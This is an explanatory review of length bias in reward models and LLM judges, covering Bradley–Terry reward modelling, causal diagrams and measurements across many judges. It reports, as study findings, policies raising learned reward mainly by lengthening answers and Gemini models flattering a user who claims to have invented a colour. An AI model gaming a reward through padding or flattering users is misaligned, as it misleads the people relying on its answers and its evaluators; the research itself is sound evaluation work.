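# Correcting length bias when reward models and LLM judges measure behavioural traits

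## What do model-based judges measure, and how can answer length distort it?

Model-based judges are AI models that score or compare the answers of other AI models. Researchers use them where no answer key exists, for instance to measure how helpful a chatbot's advice is, how much empathy it shows, or how readily it flatters the user (sycophancy). People can judge these traits too, but they are slower and more expensive, so researchers often use a model instead. These judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the scores afterwards, all of which are complicated by the fact that longer answers are sometimes better.

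Two kinds of judge are common. A reward model is a model trained on human choices between answers to give each answer a single number. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) given written instructions to evaluate answers.

### Reward models

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Its developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the reward *r*. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison:

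P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training maximizes the probability of the choices people made by reducing the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one.

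This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding five points to every reward changes no probability, so a reward of 2.4 means nothing by itself. The loss also has no term for helpfulness or any other trait. The reward model can lower the loss by using any feature of the text that predicts the human choice, including length if people chose the longer answer more often than not. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) plotted the rewards of 4,000 answers against their length, using a reward model trained on choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that reward rose strongly with length.

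### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs a prompt but no training of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it rates one answer. Reference-guided grading also gives the judge a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Many evaluators now also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that each carry points. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) add points for elements of structure, style and substance and subtract points for invented facts or irrelevant material.

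The win rate combines a judge's pairwise verdicts into a single score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) sets out to correct length bias in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%.

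The judging format affects the result. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers evaluate legal work that a language model had produced at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' pairwise choices closely matched the intended order (a mean rank correlation of 0.908), while rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers barely matched it (0.150). Yang and colleagues argue that each method defines quality differently, so the results can disagree even when evaluators judge carefully.

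Instructions to the judge do not settle how much length should count. Zheng and colleagues wrote a pairwise prompt that became a model for many later ones. In it, they tell the judge to consider the answers' depth and level of detail, and a few lines later they tell it not to let length influence the evaluation. It is hard to add detail to an answer without adding words, and they give no rule for distinguishing the two.

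### From a score to a trait

When researchers use a judge to measure a trait, they treat its score as a measure of that trait. If one model's answers have a higher average empathy score than another's, the researchers conclude that those answers show more empathy. That conclusion is sound only if the difference in scores comes from a difference in empathy.

Preference scores are less direct evidence of a trait such as helpfulness. A person who picks the better of two answers reports an overall liking, and helpfulness is only one of several things that can produce it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to choose between two medical answers and rate both on separate criteria. Across 5,168 comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one for accuracy in 39% of votes, and no higher for harmlessness in 46%. Most of these cases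 were ties, and clinicians chose the answer rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. Still, something other than accuracy must have decided well over a third of the votes.

The votes may partly reflect presentation. A statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness (a pseudo-R², a measure of fit, of 0.588 against 0.551). Elhassan and colleagues class all three as surface features, though this is debatable for completeness, since a doctor who wants a complete answer is responding to its content. In any case, the gap between preference and trait existed before any model judge was involved. A reward model that learned these votes perfectly would reproduce the same mixture, so its output would not be a measure of helpfulness alone, even if it were labelled "helpfulness".

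### Three claims about length

Suppose a user asks whether they can clean bathroom tiles with bleach. A short answer reads, "Yes. Dilute it as the label directs, leave it for a few minutes and rinse well." Two longer answers repeat this and add one sentence each. The first adds, "Never mix it with vinegar or with a cleaner containing ammonia, because the mixture gives off toxic gas." The second adds, "Bleach is a trusted household product, and clean tiles do a great deal for any bathroom's overall look."

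Both additions are 18 words long. A judge of helpfulness should rank the answer with the warning above the short one. It should rank the answer with the remark about clean tiles no higher than the short one, and perhaps a little lower, because the extra sentence wastes the reader's time.

Length bias means that a judge rewards length beyond what the trait warrants. Discussions of length often confuse this with two other claims: that scores correlate with length, and that length causes higher scores.

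A correlation between answer length and judges' rankings is the easiest to show. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings on one set of questions. The study compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote them. This rules out some innocent explanations, such as hard questions drawing long answers, but the longer answers may still have been better.

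The same doubt arises with undesirable traits. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found a modest positive correlation (0.178) between length and sycophancy score across 1,200 responses. The judges may have given responses higher scores for being longer, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. The correlation was negative in one category, where the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. That would be unlikely if the judges responded to length alone.

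A causal claim is about what would happen to the score if someone changed the answer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state the difference formally for an attribute W that an answer either has (1) or lacks (0). The naive comparison is

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0],

the average reward of answers with the attribute minus the average reward of answers without it. The causal effect is

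E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of the same answer that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. If the gloomy answers in a dataset also happen to contain more typing errors, the naive comparison charges the errors to the gloom. Reber and colleagues approximate the missing versions by having a language model rewrite the answers.

Length is an awkward attribute for this purpose because lengthening an answer also changes its content. In the bleach example, a judge that raises its score for both longer answers has responded to added text each time, but is mistaken about only one of them.

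Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similarly structured experiment on five LLM judges. In one set of pairs, the longer answer was the original expanded to about 2.8 times its length, with no improvement that should have made it win. In the other set, the shorter answer was a truncated copy, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs. On the expansion pairs, three leaned towards the longer answer, one was nearly neutral, and one leaned slightly towards the shorter. Only some of the judges therefore showed length bias, although all five favoured longer answers when the extra text was needed.

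The kind of text added also matters. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini was biased more towards apparent substance than towards word count. It always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to an equally good plain one, but obvious padding counted against an answer.

Measuring length bias requires a standard for how much a longer answer should raise the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses human preference, comparing how often a judge prefers the lengthened version of an answer with how often people do. By this standard, a good judge may respond to length, but it should prefer the longer version about as often as people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did,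 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less.

Human preference is only a proxy, though. If annotators like long answers for bad reasons, a judge that matches them exactly reproduces their error. The better standard for a trait is a gold label, a trusted judgement of that specific trait, usually made by people who know what to look for.

### The causal diagram

One diagram can show all three claims. Its five items are the model that wrote the answer, the prompt, the length of the answer, the trait and the score. An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second.

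- **Model and prompt → trait, and model and prompt → length.** A stronger model may write answers that are both more helpful and longer. A question about drug interactions calls for more words than a question about a capital city.
- **Length → trait.** Extra words can carry a warning, a missing step or an acknowledgement of the user's distress.
- **Trait → score.** This is the response that the judge is there to provide.
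- **Length → score.** This arrow bypasses the trait, and it is the length bias.

In the simplest version every effect is a straight line:

trait = γ · length + effects of model and prompt

score = α · trait + β · length + noise

One more word then raises the score by αγ + β, where αγ is the part due to improvement in the trait and β is length bias. Suppose that α is 1, γ is 0.02 and β is 0.01. An answer that grows by 100 words gains three points, two of which reflect improvement in the trait, so a correction that removed all three would understate the trait. The raw correlation between length and score also reflects the influence of model and prompt on both trait and length, so it can be positive even when γ and β are both zero.

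The value of γ is also an average over very different additions. The warning about toxic gas raises helpfulness a good deal and the remark about clean tiles does not, but a correction based only on length subtracts the same amount from both answers' scores.

Several published models have this general form. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) models a reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length and need not be linear. Xu and colleagues include both a quality term and a bias term in the Bradley–Terry formula. Other papers link length to the trait itself. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that length affects win rates mainly through the amount of information in the answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes part of the correlation between reward and length to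 genuine informativeness.

A fuller diagram would include the effect of formatting on judges' scores. Four of the five judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. When longer answers also have more headings and lists, some of the apparent effect of length is due to formatting.

Shen and colleagues call length a confounder, a variable that distorts the relation between two others. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect, because switching to another model changes the length of the answers, which changes the verdict. Both descriptions fit the diagram, but for different questions. Length confounds the relation between trait and score because it has an arrow to each. It also mediates the effect of the model on the score, because the model changes the length, and length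 affects the score both directly and through the trait. Comparing two models as if their answers had the same length removes both of these effects, so a model that scored higher by adding needed warnings loses that gain along with any gain from padding.

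## How strongly do current judges favour longer answers?

Measurements of length bias in recent judges range from a strong preference for longer answers to a mild preference for shorter ones. Some of this spread reflects real differences between judges, and some arises because the measures capture different things.

### Measures of length bias

The simplest measure is the correlation between length and score. For a reward model, researchers correlate each answer's length with its reward. For a judge that compares two answers, they correlate the difference in length with the verdict. Neither calculation requires gold labels, so researchers can use any set of judged answers. However, the correlation also includes any real link between length and the trait.

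The accuracy gap uses gold labels to reduce this problem. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, group pairs of answers by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter one, and define length bias as

LB = accuracy when the preferred answer is longer − accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter

The gap would be 100 points for a judge that always picked the longer answer, and zero for one that was right 80% of the time whatever the lengths. It can still mislead, because pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder for other reasons, such as a subtle mistake in the longer answer. A very accurate judge also has almost no gap, even if length would sway it on closer pairs. Using this measure also assumes that the human labels are free of length bias.

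A length gap can also reflect a preference for something that tends to come with length. GPT-4o had a length gap of 32.9 points when it judged answers to questions about images. Zou and colleagues then regrouped the pairs by which answer GPT-4o picked as more informative when it wasn't shown the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the rest. That 59.0-point gap fell to 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length. Some of the apparent preference for length is therefore probably a preference for answers that offer more information, even when the information is false.

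A more direct test gives the judge two answers of equal quality but different length. Soumik's score for such pairs is

b = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(judge picks the shorter answer)

This runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores zero. Pairs of answers that really are equal are hard to find. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that evaluate speech, used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. All the judges favoured the longer answer. This barely affected the ranking of the speech systems, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. However, a tie is a coarse label, so the longer of two tied answers may still be slightly better. Other researchers construct equal pairs by adding text that should not improve an answer, but their results may hold only for the kind of text they added.

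### Early findings

Early studies of reward models found very strong length effects. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined what language models learn when trained to earn high rewards. They took models that had already learned to imitate example answers and trained them further with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward answers more likely. They used three datasets: general questions with long answers (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack) and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD).

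| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

One study measured how much of the reward gain from training was not due to length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of similar length earned almost the same reward as before, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers.

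They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. Models trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned reward did.

Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged these contests, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have favoured length themselves. But length alone did not explain the wins. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than the answers from the length-trained models. Training towards a target length had evidently changed the content as well. The experiment shows that the learned rewards achieved little that a length target could not, but the extra text may still have been useful.

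The researchers also retrained the reward models on data in which the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13 but also reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of that reward model's ability to predict human choices had apparently come from length.

### Newer reward models

The correlation is weaker in some later work. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on generating training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 between reward and length across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model chose the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and its chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The prompts and models differ from those Singhal and colleagues used, so the lower figure alone does not establish a trend.

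The same reward model can appear to favour longer answers on one measure and shorter answers on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested an AllenAI reward model based on Llama 8B. Its rewards correlated positively with length (0.369) on RewardBench 2, a general test set. But on grade-school mathematics problems, it picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when that solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. Three Skywork reward models also did better with concise correct solutions, by 7.5 to 13.9 points. A model based on DeBERTa, an earlier and smaller language model, did 34.2 points better with verbose ones. Some newer reward models may have overcorrected for length, or they may simply give lower rewards to mathematical solutions with needless words.

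### Newer LLM judges on constructed pairs

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on answers of equal quality and found that it gave higher scores to answers that seemed substantive and lower scores to obviously padded ones. When they compared fifteen judges, they therefore recorded whether each answer contained elaboration instead of counting its words.

Each test pool contained 30 answers to a factual question, assembled from true and false statements so that the researchers knew the correct ranking. They added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to about half of the answers, regardless of quality. They fitted each judge's verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model that included a coefficient for elaboration. A positive coefficient means that the judge tended to favour elaborated answers. The last column shows the share of the five best answers identified by ranking on the uncorrected verdicts.

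| Judge | Pools | Elaboration coefficient | Share of best answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 1.00 |
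| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 |

These coefficients are useful for comparing judges, since all fifteen rest on the same prior assumption and the same kind of pools, but they are not absolute measurements. The size of each coefficient depends on that assumption, which cannot be tested with the verdicts. A coefficient of 1.78 therefore does not mean that an elaborated answer beats an equally good plain one about 86% of the time, as it would in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

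The cheaper judges at the top of the table favoured elaboration most and missed many of the best answers. Most of the stronger judges had small coefficients and found all five, although their rows are based on only one to three pools. The judge with the most negative coefficient could hardly recognize good answers.

Judges also differed in which length they favoured on Soumik's 50 expansion pairs, whose longer answers added no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the longer answers most, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score (−0.12). Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, so its preference for brevity is uncertain. The margins for Llama and Gemini, 22 and 20 verdicts, are much stronger evidence of a preference. Soumik also tried several remedies, including a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order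 of the answers, but none consistently reduced the bias across all the judges.

Judges that evaluate images as well as text also vary in how strongly they favour longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave such judges an original answer and a wordier version with the same meaning, and some strongly favoured the wordier one.

Simple padding seems to affect stronger judges less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark with many pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. The verbosity-bias score was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3% of LLMBar pairs, so some of its high score may reflect unstable verdicts rather than a real preference for length.

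Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated bias from instability by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after padding. Their judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they instructed all of the judges to ignore length. Each of the 500 test pairs contained two correct and complete answers, one clearer than the other.

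They padded either the worse answer, to detect judges that reward padding, or the better one, to detect judges that penalize it. Padding the worse answer changed 0% to 3% of verdicts beyond chance, and padding the better answer changed 10% to 19%. A test that padded only the worse answer, as the benchmark they adapted did, would have found almost no effect.

Some of the verdicts that changed against the padded answer may have been correct, because the better answer in each pair was better only in clarity and coherence, and padding can make an answer less clear. Either way, these results give no sign that the newest judges reward filler.

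### Newer LLM judges on natural answers

Results from unaltered answers suggest much less bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

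Taken at face value, this means length explained at most about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. With this many pairs, correlations of up to about 0.04 can easily arise by chance, so the audit cannot show which of the 21 judges is most biased. The values are also surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if better answers on MT-Bench tended to be longer. A value near zero could mean that length and quality were unrelated in these pairs, that a bias against length cancelled out a real link, or that the measure was insensitive. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against applying the result to other instructions or tasks.

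Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had a better way to account for quality, because they had human ratings of every answer. Nine LLM judges rated 5,364 answers on six dimensions, including helpfulness, completeness and conciseness. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same dimensions. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether judges favour their own answers, but as a check they estimated a separate length slope for each judge. In simplified form, the regression for judge *j* is

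judge's rating = β_j · human rating + ω_j · relative length + other terms

ω_j is the length slope, and relative length is an answer's length compared with that of other answers to the same prompt. Without the human ratings, the judges' ratings rose with length on every dimension, even conciseness. With the human ratings included, the association effectively disappeared, although the researchers give no figures for the slopes.

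This is fairly strong evidence that length bias was small on those answers. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged only 0.28, but such measures can be misleading when most ratings fall into the same category. Noise in the human ratings would normally leave some association with length, yet almost none remained. The main weakness is that the regression would treat any length bias shared by annotators and judges as quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share such preferences. They collected the judgments in November 2024, so the results don't cover newer models.

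### Why the results differ

All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which makes the disagreement easy to see.

| Judge | Preference for expanded answers (Soumik) | Correlation on natural pairs (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
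| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The answers in each of Soumik's pairs differed little except in the added text, so even a modest length bias could decide the verdict. Natural answers also differ in accuracy, relevance and style, which can outweigh the same bias. A few pairs with very large length differences can also dominate a correlation with raw length differences, hiding a small but consistent preference in the other pairs.

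The measured length bias depends on which pairs are tested, even when the judge and the measure stay the same. On the ordinary pairs in LLMBar, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was correct under the gold labels 56% of the time. On one of the benchmark's adversarial subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, though it was correct only 13% of the time. A test on ordinary pairs alone would have missed this bias, because the longer answer was often the better one in those pairs.

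Studies also disagree partly because they add different kinds of text. Judges tend to penalize obvious filler, but some reward substantial-looking elaboration that adds nothing. Studies can use "verbosity bias" for either response, so one that pads answers with filler and one that adds confident-sounding clauses may reach opposite conclusions about the same judge.

Newer and stronger judges generally show less length bias, but a more capable judge is not always less biased. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured expanded answers more strongly than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Instructions may also affect the bias. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, whereas Soumik's baseline prompt was minimal.

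Evaluators who adjust scores therefore cannot assume that the judge favours length. Subtracting points for each extra word might improve the scores given by a judge like Llama 3.3-70B, but it would make the error worse for a judge that favours brevity. A correction estimated for one judge may fail for another, so evaluators who switch need to measure the bias again with the new judge, their own instructions and the kind of answers they will score. Even then, a single length slope can correct too little for some of a judge's scores and too much for others. GPT-4o-mini overrates empty elaboration but marks down obvious padding, so a penalty large enough to correct the first error would penalise padded answers a second time.

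## When is length part of the trait itself?

A judge that gives padded answers lower scores is wrong only if padding does not affect the trait being measured. If the trait is helpfulness, and padding makes an answer less helpful by wasting the reader's time, the lower score may be correct. The right adjustment for length therefore depends on how evaluators define the trait, and they cannot get that definition from the judge's scores.

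### Information and desirability

Hu and colleagues propose that a judge's opinion of an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer's content is given the prompt.

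In a test of this split, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions in several styles, then judged each set of answers against its own ordinary ones. A win rate of 50% therefore means no difference.

Some styles changed an answer's desirability but kept its information mass about the same. Answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail won far less than half the time, while logically argued answers won more than half. In the simplest test, Hu and colleagues tripled an answer's length without adding information by pasting it three times, and the win rate fell below 50%.

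Other styles changed the amount of information. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. Ten reward models also scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Since repetition lowered the win rate and detail raised it, GPT-4's choices depended on something other than the number of words.

People responded to detail in much the same way. Hu and colleagues had 25 technology professionals and researchers compare the same answers.

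| Style, compared with GPT-4's ordinary answers | Win rate with people | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |

The win rate of detailed answers was 50.8 points higher than that of concise answers when people judged, and 49.9 points higher when GPT-4 did. Judged against human preference, GPT-4 showed almost no length bias in this comparison. Removing the whole effect of length would have removed a difference that people also saw.

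Longer answers won more often only up to a point. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write to set lengths, the win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% for answers averaging 708 words. It then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although information mass was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. But if that is right, desirability depends on length and is not as separate from information mass as the definitions imply.

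Entropy also does not distinguish information the user needs from information they do not. In the bleach example, the warning about toxic gas and the remark about clean tiles are both new text, so both could add to information mass. Hu and colleagues could say that the irrelevant remark lowers desirability, but someone would still have to decide what is relevant. Their experiments help explain why judges prefer longer answers, but they do not show how much of that preference a measure of helpfulness should keep.

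### Completeness and the reader's time

The main argument for counting length towards helpfulness is that a short answer can leave out useful information. The short bleach answer, for example, leaves out the warning about toxic gas.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same debate among researchers who study essay marking. Some see length as a legitimate sign of quality, because a writer needs a certain number of words to develop an argument. Others see it as partly or wholly irrelevant to quality, and consider its effect on marks a bias.

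The first analysis used 2,389 English essays that secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland had written in 30 minutes. The students' English proficiency and some background variables explained 38% of the variation in expert marks. Adding essay length raised this to 62%. The experts may have overvalued length, or length may have reflected some part of writing skill that the proficiency measures missed.

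Fleckenstein and colleagues then asked 84 trainee teachers to mark essays from the same collection. They chose short, medium and long essays with matching expert marks, so a marker who agreed with the experts would favour no length. The trainees gave longer essays lower marks, especially when the essays were weak. Among essays that the experts had given 2 out of 5, the trainees gave the short ones an average of 2.33 and the long ones 1.49.

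If the expert marks were correct, the trainees were biased against length. But if the experts overvalued length, a short essay with the same expert mark as a long one was the better essay, and the trainees may not have been biased. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more plausible that the experts were right to give length some weight. No one can confirm this from the marks alone, and evaluators face the same problem when they use human labels to check a model-based judge.

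The role of length also depends on the task and the trait being scored. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that an argumentative essay needs room to develop its points, while readers usually expect an e-mail to be concise. They also review a study of primary-school writing in which text length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of content but only at 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. Evaluators who score several traits in the same texts may therefore need to treat length differently for each trait.

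The reply to the argument from completeness is that reading takes time. Once an answer contains everything the user needs, further words make it slower to use. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench around this cost. Its 304 prompts all call for short answers. They include unclear messages such as "help", factual questions with one answer, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. They then measured

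excess length = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

in characters. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by an order of magnitude.

This measure is narrower than helpfulness. A wrong one-word answer has little or no excess, and useful text can count as excess. For example, if a user asks for a command that deletes old files, a warning that the deletion is permanent adds as much excess as a compliment of the same length. The benchmark also leaves out the cases where completeness matters most, because every prompt has an adequate short answer.

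The two arguments are compatible. A simple way to combine them is

helpfulness of an *n*-word answer = value of its content − *c* · *n*

where *c* is the cost to the reader of one more word. Extra words raise helpfulness as long as they are worth more than *c* each, and lower it after that. In the causal diagram, this means that γ, the effect of length on the trait, can be positive for a short answer and negative for one that is already complete. A judge should then lower its score for pure padding. Whether the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were right to turn against padded answers therefore depends partly on *c*.

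The word "helpfulness" does not determine *c*. OpenAI (2024), in its guidelines for model behaviour, gives the example of a request for code with no further context. The model could return only the code or add an explanation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the better choice is hard to derive from a principle such as helpfulness. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Whether to add the explanation is a choice between thoroughness and efficiency, and the default does not specify how to trade one against the other.

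### Sycophancy

A longer answer can be more or less sycophantic than a short one, because both praise and honest criticism take words. *The Granularity Gap*, Patrick Keough's audit of Gemini models, shows how much the relation between length and score can vary within a single trait. Keough wrote or generated 350 prompts that invite sycophancy, in seven categories. LLM judges scored each response from 1 (refuses or stays neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically endorses a false or harmful premise).

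The overall correlation of 0.178 between length and score concealed large differences between categories.

| Category | What the user does | Correlation of length with sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Authority Pressure | Claims expertise to press a false statement | +0.548 |
| Unethical Proposals | Asks for help with a morally doubtful plan | +0.510 |
| Egotistical Validation | Demands praise for their intellect or abilities | −0.163 |

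The correlations in the other four categories were positive, but Keough could not separate judge bias from real flattery. The audit used responses as the models wrote them, so length and content varied together. To separate bias from flattery, he would have needed responses that differed in length but were equally sycophantic, or reliable human scores for each response.

The human scores were too weak to fill the gap. Five people, including Keough and three members of his family, rated 73 responses. They agreed poorly on how severe the sycophancy was (the average kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.21), and their average scores correlated at only 0.23 with the main judge's.

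A real link between length and sycophancy is plausible in the two categories with the highest correlations. A model can refuse an unethical request in one sentence, but going along with it may take several paragraphs. The judges could still prefer longer responses even though the correlation in Egotistical Validation is negative. If they did, the true correlation between length and sycophancy in that category would be more negative than −0.163.

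A single adjustment fitted to all the responses would therefore have different effects in different categories. Because the overall correlation is positive, it would lower the scores of long responses relative to short ones. Where long responses really were more sycophantic, this would hide some of the sycophancy. Among the demands for praise, it would raise the relative scores of short, effusive replies, which already had the highest scores.

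The effect of added words also depends on how the amount of sycophancy is defined. In one prompt from the audit, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model agreed, called the user a visionary and compared them to Leonardo da Vinci, and its response received the maximum score. If sycophancy means the strongest endorsement in a response, another paragraph of equally strong praise would not make this one more sycophantic. If it means the total amount of flattery, every added compliment would. If it means the share of the response that is flattery, adding a paragraph of honest doubts would make the response less sycophantic, even if all the praise remained.

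The human raters and the main judge in the audit seem to have understood sycophancy differently. Keough found that refusing a request and not flattering the user were strongly correlated for the human raters (0.71) but nearly unrelated for the judge on the same responses (0.07). Adding a refusal to a flattering response should therefore make it less sycophantic as the human raters understood the trait, but make little difference on the judge's scale. Evaluators would need to choose between these readings before they could call a change in score, or the lack of one, a bias.

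### Verbosity and responsiveness

Verbosity is the clearest case of a trait that includes length, but researchers define it differently. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on testing AI agents with simulated users, includes a rubric for rating how wordy a response is for the request. A response can count as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich, insightful detail. Borisov and colleagues instead count only the text beyond a minimal answer.

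Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, defined verbosity in a third way, as giving more information than the user requested. He collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as judges, but none rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. Across model averages, word count correlated at 0.87 with the judges' verbosity ratings and at 0.44 with the human ratings. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings are nearly reducible to length, while people give length only moderate weight.

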